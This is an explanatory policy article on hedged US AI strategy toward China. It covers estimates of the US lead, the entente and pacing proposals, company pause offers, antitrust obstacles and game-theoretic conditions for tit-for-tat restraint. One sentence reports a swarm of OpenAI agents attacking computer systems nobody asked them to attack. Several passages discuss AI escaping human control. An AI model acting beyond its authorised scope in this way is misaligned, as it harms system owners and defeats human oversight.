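# Hedged AI strategies: building a lead over China while offering mutual restraint

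## What problem is a hedged AI strategy meant to solve?

A hedged AI strategy is a policy for a country that leads in AI and cannot tell what its closest rival wants. In its main version, the United States and its allies keep building a lead over China while offering to slow down, or to limit how they use AI, if China verifiably does the same.

A hedged AI strategy is meant to deal with uncertainty about China's intentions. American officials can count Chinese data centres and test Chinese models, but they cannot observe what the Chinese leadership would do with a decisive advantage in AI, or what it would give up to keep the United States from getting one. An American sprint could set off a contest that neither side needed if Beijing mainly wants to be safe, while American restraint could help Beijing dominate if that is its aim. Washington has to act before it knows which of these Beijing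 wants, and it may never know.

The choice is easier to discuss with two simplified types of rival. A security-seeking China prefers mutual restraint to gaining an advantage, while an expansionist China prefers the advantage. Neither type describes the actual Chinese leadership, because real governments contain officials of both sorts and change over time.

### Computing power and the American lead

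Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the programmes that build them. Developers train these systems by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips, and a system's capability depends heavily on the amount of computation used. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has written several of the central essays in this debate. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) notes that more than a decade of evidence supports "scaling laws", the pattern in which general ability grows with computing power. Computing power is also a convenient measure for lawmakers to use in deciding which models to regulate. Anthropic's companion to the essay, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes safety rules only for large developers, and only for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

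Governments can restrict chips more easily than ideas because chips are physical goods and few firms can make the best ones. Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell advanced chips or chipmaking tools abroad, or to give foreign firms remote use of them. The United States has applied broad controls to China since October 2022, and the hardware gap is now wide. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia. However, Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the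 end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power China had.

A sevenfold difference in hardware has coincided with a lead of months. A lead is how far one country's best AI is ahead of another's, and analysts usually measure it by taking a Chinese model and finding when an American model first did as well. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

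Estimates from 2026 vary more widely. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). That same month, Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", based on a 2.7% lead for Anthropic's top model in March (Business Today, 2026). The two findings may not conflict, since a few percentage points on a test can take months to gain.

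Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest American models in tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites and apps. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, found K3 significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) guessed that K3 was six months behind the American models overall, and at least four. He also thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use, which is a reason to give the coding result less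 weight.

By late November, the worry was about Chinese models falling behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that they might fall as much as nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A lead of four to nine months fits most of this evidence, though Fedasiuk reads it differently.

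A government considering a slowdown would need a different measure of the gap. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the backward-looking gap from the forward-looking one, which is the time the laggard will need to match today's best models. Estimating the forward-looking gap requires forecasts of chips, talent and how much new AI will help its own developers. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Some of China's capability is homegrown, and some comes from American models and smuggled chips, so the answer depends partly on what Washington can cut off.

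### Two ways to misread a rival

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the general form of the dilemma in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which compares two accounts of how states end up in conflict. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare teaching note on his chapter, lists the steps of each.

In the spiral model, one state punishes or threatens another and expects better behaviour. The other state, angry or frightened, widens its aims or becomes more willing to fight for them. The first state decides that it was too mild and punishes harder, so two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. Under this model, conciliation is the safer policy.

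In the deterrence model, one state makes a concession and expects goodwill in return, but the other concludes that its threats worked and makes new demands. When the first state finally stands firm, the other no longer believes its warnings and pushes too far. In this model, the safer policy is to stand firm from the start. Notes at adambrown.info on Jervis's writing about misperception link the spiral model to the First World War and the failure of deterrence to the Second.

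States caught in a spiral have trouble noticing it. The MIT note explains that states underrate their own aggressiveness, believe that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this, so they mistake a frightened reaction for malice. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, traces one kind of spiral to the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself also threaten its neighbours. AI fits that description closely, because a data centre used to design medicines can also be used to design weapons, and an outsider cannot easily tell the difference.

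Each model fits some rivals. According to the MIT note, much depends on whether the other state is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one. Threats are safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor and is only probing. Concessions are riskier when the other state is strong, and when what is conceded is cumulative, meaning that having some makes it easier to take more. China is strong and AI is cumulative, which argues for firmness. But firmness is also more dangerous, according to the note, against a state that believes its claims are legitimate, and Beijing plainly sees its wish for advanced technology as legitimate. These criteria can't settle how firm to be with China without knowledge of its aims.

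That leaves Washington exposed to two errors: treating a security-seeking China as expansionist, and treating an expansionist China as security-seeking.

Building a lead without offering restraint risks a race that both governments would have preferred to avoid. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, compare it to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, should probably run, but two runners who start side by side should agree to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib add that a country which expects its rival to leap ahead may attack first because it thinks war now is better than war later. A race also leaves less time for safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before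 models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He wrote this after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

If the United States treated an expansionist China as security-seeking, it would lose its lead, perhaps permanently. Goldstein and Salib concede that some races have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the one before. AI would be such a race if capable AI speeds up further AI progress or economic growth, and a few months given away early could then grow into a much larger deficit. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and warns that powerful AI might make autocratic repression permanent.

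His comparison assumes a gap several times larger than any current estimate of the American lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, which depends on what type of rival China is.

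### The entente strategy

The best-known plan for using an AI lead comes from Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace", published in October 2024. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use military superiority as a stick and offer, as a carrot, a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its effort to promote democracy. Amodei likened this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. As more countries signed up, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest and taking the bargain.

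Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* restates the plan in more detail. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another against hostile AI, refuse to use AI for repression, and spread its benefits, for instance by aligning their approval rules for new medicines. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other states that met its standards. Ideally the whole world would join. If it did not, the democracies would be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. Anthropic has similarly sketched two outcomes for 2028, with democracies holding a commanding lead if Washington tightens chip controls and disrupts distillation, and the Chinese Communist Party close to the frontier if Washington does not.

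The plan has drawn several objections. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, faults Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Bauschard's essay gives one reason he might be right. If AI grows powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, the United States may no longer control it.

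The entente would offer China technology, medicines and economic growth in exchange for ceasing to compete and accepting the coalition's standards, while the coalition would keep or extend its lead. A hedged strategy offers the coalition's restraint. The United States would delay more powerful models or renounce certain uses of them, and China would do the same while remaining a rival with its own political system and AI programme. The difference is large for a security-seeking China because it fears American superiority, which a share of the benefits would leave in place.

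Amodei's later writing moves somewhat toward such an offer. In the last step of the three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent they can verify compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) repeats that Washington should seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still rejects a pause and believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

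### What makes a strategy hedged

Under a hedged strategy, the leading country continues to train new models and buy chips, and it keeps its export controls unless it has agreed to change them. It also offers to restrain itself if its rival does the same, and it sets a rule for how it will respond if the rival accepts, refuses or cheats.

The restraint can take two forms. Pace restraint means slowing or pausing the development of more capable AI. Use restraint means developing it but promising not to use it in certain ways, such as to threaten another state's survival. In a standing offer, the leader states its conditions publicly and keeps the offer open until the rival accepts it or the leader withdraws it.

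Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China in AI. It announces that it will postpone its next, much larger training run for as long as China postpones a comparable run and lets inspectors check. If China agrees, both wait. If China refuses, the United States starts its run on schedule and keeps the offer open. If China agrees but inspectors then find a hidden data centre operating, the United States resumes training. The United States should specify in advance whether China could restore the deal by complying again.

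The table shows how this differs from the other strategies.

| Strategy | If China holds back | If China presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional racing | The US presses ahead | The US presses ahead |
| Unilateral slowing | The US holds back | The US holds back |
| Treaty in place of competition | Both hold back by agreement | The US must restart a competition it had set aside |
| Entente | The US keeps its lead and shares benefits if China meets the coalition's terms | The US keeps its lead and tries to isolate China |
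| Hedged strategy | The US holds back as far as it offered to | The US presses ahead and the offer stays open |

Under both unconditional racing and unilateral slowing, the United States does the same thing regardless of China's conduct. If no deal with China proves possible, tilmanr and Schaeffer favour a form of unilateral slowing in which American companies still pace themselves. This is why they care so much about how fast China could catch up in the meantime.

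Goldstein and Salib come closest to proposing a treaty in place of competition. They propose a joint frontier AI laboratory that the United States and China would control equally, with equal shares of the tax revenue from its profits, and they contrast it with attempts to keep chips from China. Their plan replaces the effort to stay ahead with cooperation, whereas a hedged strategy continues that effort during the talks and stops or slows it only when China has accepted the terms and begun to carry them out.

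## What do the proposals offer, and on what conditions?

Between April 2025 and September 2026, American researchers, think tanks and AI companies published several plans that combine competition with some kind of restraint. The plans differ on who would make the offer, what that party would hold back, what would trigger the restraint, how each side would check on the other, and what would happen if China refused. Few settle all five points, and Beijing cannot accept terms that a plan leaves out.

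### Plans for the US government

An early example is the "dual-track strategy" that Brundage and Werner (2025) propose in *America First Meets Safety First*. They expect China to build very powerful AI whatever Washington does, and think export controls have slowed it down but only postpone the outcome. They also argue that a tenfold increase in computing power yields much less than a tenfold gain in performance, so the United States can't rely on scale to stay ahead forever. They want Washington to keep competing while reassuring Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Communist Party's authority, which is a form of use restraint. The two governments would also agree on guardrails against catastrophic harm, and each would check the other mainly by tracking the use of computing power.

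Brundage and Werner describe a general posture more than a specific offer. They don't name a training run that the United States would postpone, or an event that would oblige it to postpone one. If China declined to cooperate, the competitive track would presumably continue. They do set a rough deadline for an agreement, which is before Beijing mobilises its industry behind AI. They think that if the Communist Party came to see American AI as a threat to its rule, China could build a data centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States could.

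The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a more explicit reason for seeking both a lead and cooperation. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, it recommends extending the American lead to gain time to manage the risks of automated AI research, and also creating "option value for international cooperation" on those risks. Washington could later use that time to negotiate a deal.

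*Before parity*, an April 2026 essay in China Books Review, proposes more definite terms. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic had just revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company let a limited group of institutions use Mythos first so that they could repair their systems. The essay would turn this practice into a rule between governments. Any new model that crossed a defined capability threshold above the state of the art would trigger a "defensive catch-up period". Beijing would promise to show the same restraint if one of its own models overtook the American ones.

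The essay also suggests that, in exchange for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to test the software of an agreed list of important Chinese firms, with a cap on usage. Deeper cooperation would depend on measurable changes in China's conduct in cyberspace. The United States could observe some of those changes without inspectors, by watching for intrusions into its own networks.

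But the China Books Review essay gives neither the height of the threshold nor the length of the catch-up period, and it is unclear whether the leader would stop training or only delay release. The Chinese pledge would also require nothing of Beijing until a Chinese model took the lead, which is when Washington would have the least leverage to hold China to it. According to the essay, credible talks on governance are unlikely before China has comparable capabilities, as was the case with the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons. Brundage and Werner, by contrast, want to reach a settlement before China mobilises. If the essay is right about timing, an offer made today would mostly establish a norm that will matter later.

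The most detailed diplomatic agenda came from a liberal think tank. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) set five goals for AI talks that the two governments had planned for that September:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require steps to slow its development in future
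- a working group, with a date for its next meeting, on how each side uses tests and restrictions to pace AI
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and on keeping control of AI
- a joint statement by Presidents Trump and Xi.

None of these would slow any AI project by itself. The definition comes closest, because it could later serve as a trigger. Its wording comes from a post in which Chinese state television asked for a distinction between genuine threats and ordinary technological competition.

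The research declaration is the only item for which the Center for American Progress considers what to do if China does not reciprocate. The Center suggests that the United States might publish some safety practices anyway, because Chinese developers who used them would be less likely to lose control of their models. It also argues that better alignment techniques do not provide a long-term competitive advantage. This second argument is doubtful. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *An Alien Mind*, observes that progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Publishing a similar discovery could help a rival build more useful models as well as safer ones.

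### A treaty that binds only near a danger threshold

A shared definition of danger could become the basis of a conditional treaty. Governments would sign it now, but they would have to stop only once tests showed that AI was close to an agreed danger point, such as the ability to escape human control. Neither country would have to give up anything at signing, and both might find it easier to agree while they were still unsure who would be ahead when AI reached that point.

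The idea resembles an earlier scheme for companies, *Coordinated Pausing*, in which developers would pause together when evaluations found dangerous capabilities in a model. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that leading labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

It would be hard to agree on what "sufficiently" means. The Center for American Progress would start with a narrow definition and widen it over time, but it accepts that either side can always find a way to refuse one. Measuring capability may be even harder. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and finds it increasingly difficult to tell exactly how capable a model is. A country could therefore cross the threshold before anyone knew. To be safe, a treaty would need to set its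 trigger well below the real danger point, which would bring back some of the disadvantage the conditional design was meant to avoid.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed deal is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group's call for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries, with several companies in several countries scaling up slowly.

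Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal would work. After a series of alarming advances in AI, an American president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, which is possible because only a few companies design or manufacture them. They then look for existing chips, finding giant data centres easily and tracing most of the other chips through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of all chips. The owners move these chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors can inspect them using monitoring technology that would take one or two years to get ready.

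AI development continues at these sites under a capability limit. Both countries raise the limit together and at the same rate, and companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training and selling models. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those systems to work out how to align more powerful ones. They also confine AI-driven economic growth to monitored zones. Without this restriction, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years.

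Plan A also tries to deter cheating by having the countries place their newest computers where the other side can reach them. A government that broke the deal would risk losing the hardware it needed to benefit from cheating. Plan A treats the arrangement as temporary, because chips that inspectors miss and steady improvements in algorithms would gradually weaken it.

Some readers of the AI Futures Project announcement thought Plan A relies too much on controlling hardware. One commenter argued that if researchers kept publishing better algorithms, somebody might eventually build superhuman AI on computers too modest for inspectors to notice. Another reader called this overstated because Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The project replied that "Plan S", which would provide much more time, is a serious proposal and might be better. The critics' point has some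 force, since inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can detect a better algorithm.

A more fundamental objection is political. In the scenario, China agrees partly because it is losing the race, so a tie enforced by treaty would be an improvement. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that would attract Beijing, including access to algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

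How pace restraint affects the American lead depends on the form it takes. If each country postpones its next training run by the same number of months, the lead stays roughly where it was. If both work up to the same capability limit, as in Plan A, the lead disappears. A hedged strategy can use either version, but Washington would have to say which one it was offering.

### What the companies have offered

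In June 2026, Anthropic made the clearest conditional offer by a company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. This had not happened, but by May Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. The length of the tasks AI models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months.

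The offer depends on two conditions. Developers would first need systems to verify that others around the world had slowed down, and to stop anyone from using the slowdown to get ahead secretly. Other developers at or near the frontier would then have to slow down verifiably. If both conditions held, the company writes, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause".

Anthropic says that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries, so an agreement among American companies alone would not be enough. It also says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes, but it does not propose any of these terms. It admits that verification would be hard, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and earlier arms control systems took decades to build, longer than the company thinks the world has. The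 Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex form of AI arms control. Anthropic has promised to research the missing verification systems, so its own work could mean it has to honour the offer sooner.

OpenAI developed its position in two essays. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow frontier development when needed. They also planned to build an automated AI researcher, and thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

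Three months later Pachocki went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which governments, outside auditors or international bodies could then enforce.

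OpenAI promises to withhold scaling if it has doubts about safety, whatever its rivals do, whereas Anthropic offers to hold back if its rivals do. OpenAI's promise needs no verification and could start at once, but it gives a Chinese developer no reason to slow down, and OpenAI alone decides when scaling has become too dangerous. The essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that OpenAI published another post on the same day, reporting that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own.

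Employees of the leading labs signed an open letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (full text in TheZvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). Amodei and Pachocki both signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it.

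The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter's signers did not call for a pause. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary. The letter does not commit any company to anything or define how pacing would work. It is mainly useful as evidence that people at competing labs would welcome a way to slow down together.

### Can a company credibly warn about a race it is trying to win?

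Critics doubted the companies' motives from the start. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before its June statement. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of him.

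The broadest attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised, says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. The signers included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Anthropic had meanwhile raised over $81 billion in the largest share offering ever.

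Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* the Center for AI Safety's complaint that in February Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing more dangerous models, by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic had defended itself before the statement appeared. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that in September the company answered a researcher's accusation by pointing to what it called the strongest safeguards. In June, Anthropic had said it was staying in the race because, if one lab paused alone, another would become the front-runner and the world would still have no way to decide together how fast to go. It also argued that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers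 catch up.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that this argument might be right. He isn't sure what a company should do if it believes it can build a dangerous technology more safely than its competitors. But he thinks that anyone who takes on that task has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it necessary, and that Anthropic's leaders have not done so.

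Soares has the better criticism. Racing while offering to stop is not hypocritical in itself, because every hedged strategy involves doing both. Amodei was therefore consistent when he signed the pacing letter in late July, within days of warning, as Willison notes, that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than American ones. Anthropic's offer is weak because it currently requires no sacrifice from the company. Nobody can verify a worldwide slowdown yet, so the conditions cannot be met and Anthropic can keep the offer open while it develops new models at full speed. The February change made this worse by removing commitments that did not depend on anyone else. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing the missing terms, including which developers count as "near the frontier" and what evidence would convince it that they had slowed.

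### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law may prevent the labs from making a deal even if they all want one. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint decision to delay better models could look like such an agreement. The companies' safety motives might not protect them, particularly if customers paid more or waited longer as a result.

Three years before its pause offer, Anthropic (2023) asked US regulators to explain what kinds of coordination on safety existing antitrust law permits. The company was still concerned about this in 2026, when it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", in a statement that the Center for American Progress quotes. In September, the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together on pacing, but their letter, published by the New York State Assembly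 (2026), does not protect the labs from federal antitrust law.

A lab that slows down on its own, as OpenAI says it would, avoids the antitrust problem because it has made no agreement with a competitor. Mandatory safety standards would also avoid it because each company would be obeying the government. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Anthropic's offer carries more antitrust risk than OpenAI's because it depends on what other companies do, and a verified slowdown would probably require the labs to exchange information about their training plans. This risk gives the companies another reason to ask Washington for help, in addition to their lack of authority to negotiate with China.

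### Standing offers and calls for talks

The table compares the proposals on the five points.

| Proposal | Who makes the offer | What they hold back | Trigger | Checking | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-track strategy | US government | Attempts to destabilise China's government; unsafe AI, under agreed guardrails | None named | Tracking of computing power | Competition continues |
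| Defensive catch-up period | US government | Unclear: training or only release | A model crosses a set capability threshold | None specified for AI; the US watches China's conduct in cyberspace | Cooperation goes no deeper |
| Five deliverables | US government | Nothing at first | A "genuine security threat", still to be defined | Left to later talks | The US may publish some safety research anyway |
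| Conditional treaty | Both governments | Development past a danger threshold | Tests show that AI is close to the threshold | Agreed tests | No treaty |
| Plan A | US president | AI above a shared capability limit | The two governments reach a deal | Chip tracing and audited data centres | China accepts in the scenario |
| Anthropic's offer | One company | Frontier development | Other frontier developers verifiably slow down | Systems that do not exist yet | Anthropic carries on |
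| OpenAI's position | One company | Further scaling | OpenAI's own doubts about safety | None for its own restraint | OpenAI holds back anyway |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Lab employees | Nothing | None | They ask governments to develop tools | Not addressed |

Only Anthropic's statement resembles an actual standing offer. The company has published its main conditions and set no closing date. But it wrote that it expects it would pause, which is weaker than a promise, and it speaks for only one lab. The defensive catch-up period would become a standing offer if an American president adopted it and supplied the missing numbers. Plan A contains the terms of a possible treaty, but the two governments would have to negotiate it before either held back.

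None of the other proposals is a standing offer to China. Brundage and Werner want talks that might later produce an offer, as does the Center for American Progress, and the lab employees want the tools that would make an offer possible. OpenAI's promise to withhold scaling is unilateral, so China has nothing to accept.

Only the US government could make an offer on behalf of every American lab, and in September it publicly opposed a pause. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress sees some hope in his reasoning, since Chinese cooperation would remove that obstacle, though it concedes that Washington might still refuse. A standing offer would let Washington find out whether Bessent was right about China without slowing down first.

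## When can tit-for-tat hold two AI programmes to a slower pace?

An offer to slow down only if China does relies on reciprocity, meaning that each government holds back because it expects the other to respond to a breach. The simplest such arrangement is tit-for-tat pacing, in which each country matches the other's speed of AI development step by step. Game theory gives fairly precise conditions under which two rivals will keep to it, and AI development may not meet all of them.

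### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Here, cooperating means holding back on AI and defecting means pressing ahead. In the standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate (R, the reward for mutual cooperation) and 1 point if both defect (P, the punishment for mutual defection). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (T, the temptation to defect) and the other player gets 0 (S, the "sucker's payoff").

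Someone who plays only once should defect. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Both players can work this out, so they both defect and each get 1 point, when they could each have had 3 by cooperating.

Repetition helps because a player who defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. But this works only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, since nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

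These payoffs describe an expansionist rival. A security-seeking China would have the 5 and the 3 reversed. It would gain nothing by cheating and would press ahead only if it feared that the United States was about to do so. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore the harder case. If reciprocity can restrain even a rival that would like to cheat, Washington can offer mutual restraint without first working out which type of rival it faces.

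### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited academics and computer hobbyists to submit programs to play the repeated game. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and one that moved at random, and Axelrod ranked them by average score. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It won again in a second tournament with 63 strategies, where the players did not know how long each match would last. Axelrod credited its success to five qualities: it never defected first, it retaliated, it forgave, it did not try to beat its opponent, and it was simple.

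Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. But the field suited tit-for-tat, because entrants knew it had won the first tournament and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. The average program cooperated 75% of the time.

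When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, cooperation fell to 65% and tit-for-tat lost its lead. It also finished outside the top 16 in a larger field of 272 strategies, where machine learning had produced most of the leaders. Borufsen's program beat tit-for-tat in both settings. It mostly plays tit-for-tat, but it has routines for escaping cycles of retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent is cooperating enough. A pacing agreement could copy both features by including a procedure for ending disputes and a scheduled review of the other side's record.

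The tournaments are only a rough guide to dealing with China. A program that did badly against one opponent could make up the points against 60 others, whereas the United States has one main rival in AI.

### How quickly must cheating come to light?

In Axelrod's game, each player sees the other's move immediately, but a government might cheat on an AI agreement for months before anyone noticed. The length of that delay largely determines whether the agreement can last.

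Let d be the weight a government puts on next month compared with this month. If d is 0.95, a point next month is worth 0.95 of a point today. One reason to discount the future is that the race might end. A government that saw a 5% chance of that each month would use a d of 0.95 and expect the race to last another 20 months on average.

Suppose that both countries hold back, and that cheating comes to light after k months and ends cooperation for good. A government that keeps the agreement gets R every month, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A government that cheats gets T for k months and P in every month after that. Its total is [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

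R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k,

which simplifies to

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If d is 0.95, then d^k is 0.513 at 13 months and 0.488 at 14, so cooperation holds with a detection delay of 13 months but fails at 14. Keeping the agreement is worth 60 points, while cheating is worth 58.9 if it stays hidden for 13 months and 61.0 if it stays hidden for 14.

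Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) derives the same condition for agreements between states in continuous time. His delay covers the time needed to respond as well as to detect, so the 13 months would have to include any weeks analysts spent debating satellite photographs and a president spent deciding what to do. He also points out that governments have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. Beijing's lack of interest in a pacing deal might therefore reflect poor monitoring as much as hostile aims.

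Thirteen months is the best case, because no punishment deters more than ending cooperation forever. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) explains that if any strategy can sustain cooperation under given conditions, permanent retaliation can too. It is also dangerous to use, because a single experimental defection by an opponent ends cooperation for the rest of the match. For this reason it finished 52nd in Axelrod's second tournament, the worst result among the 39 programs that never defected first.

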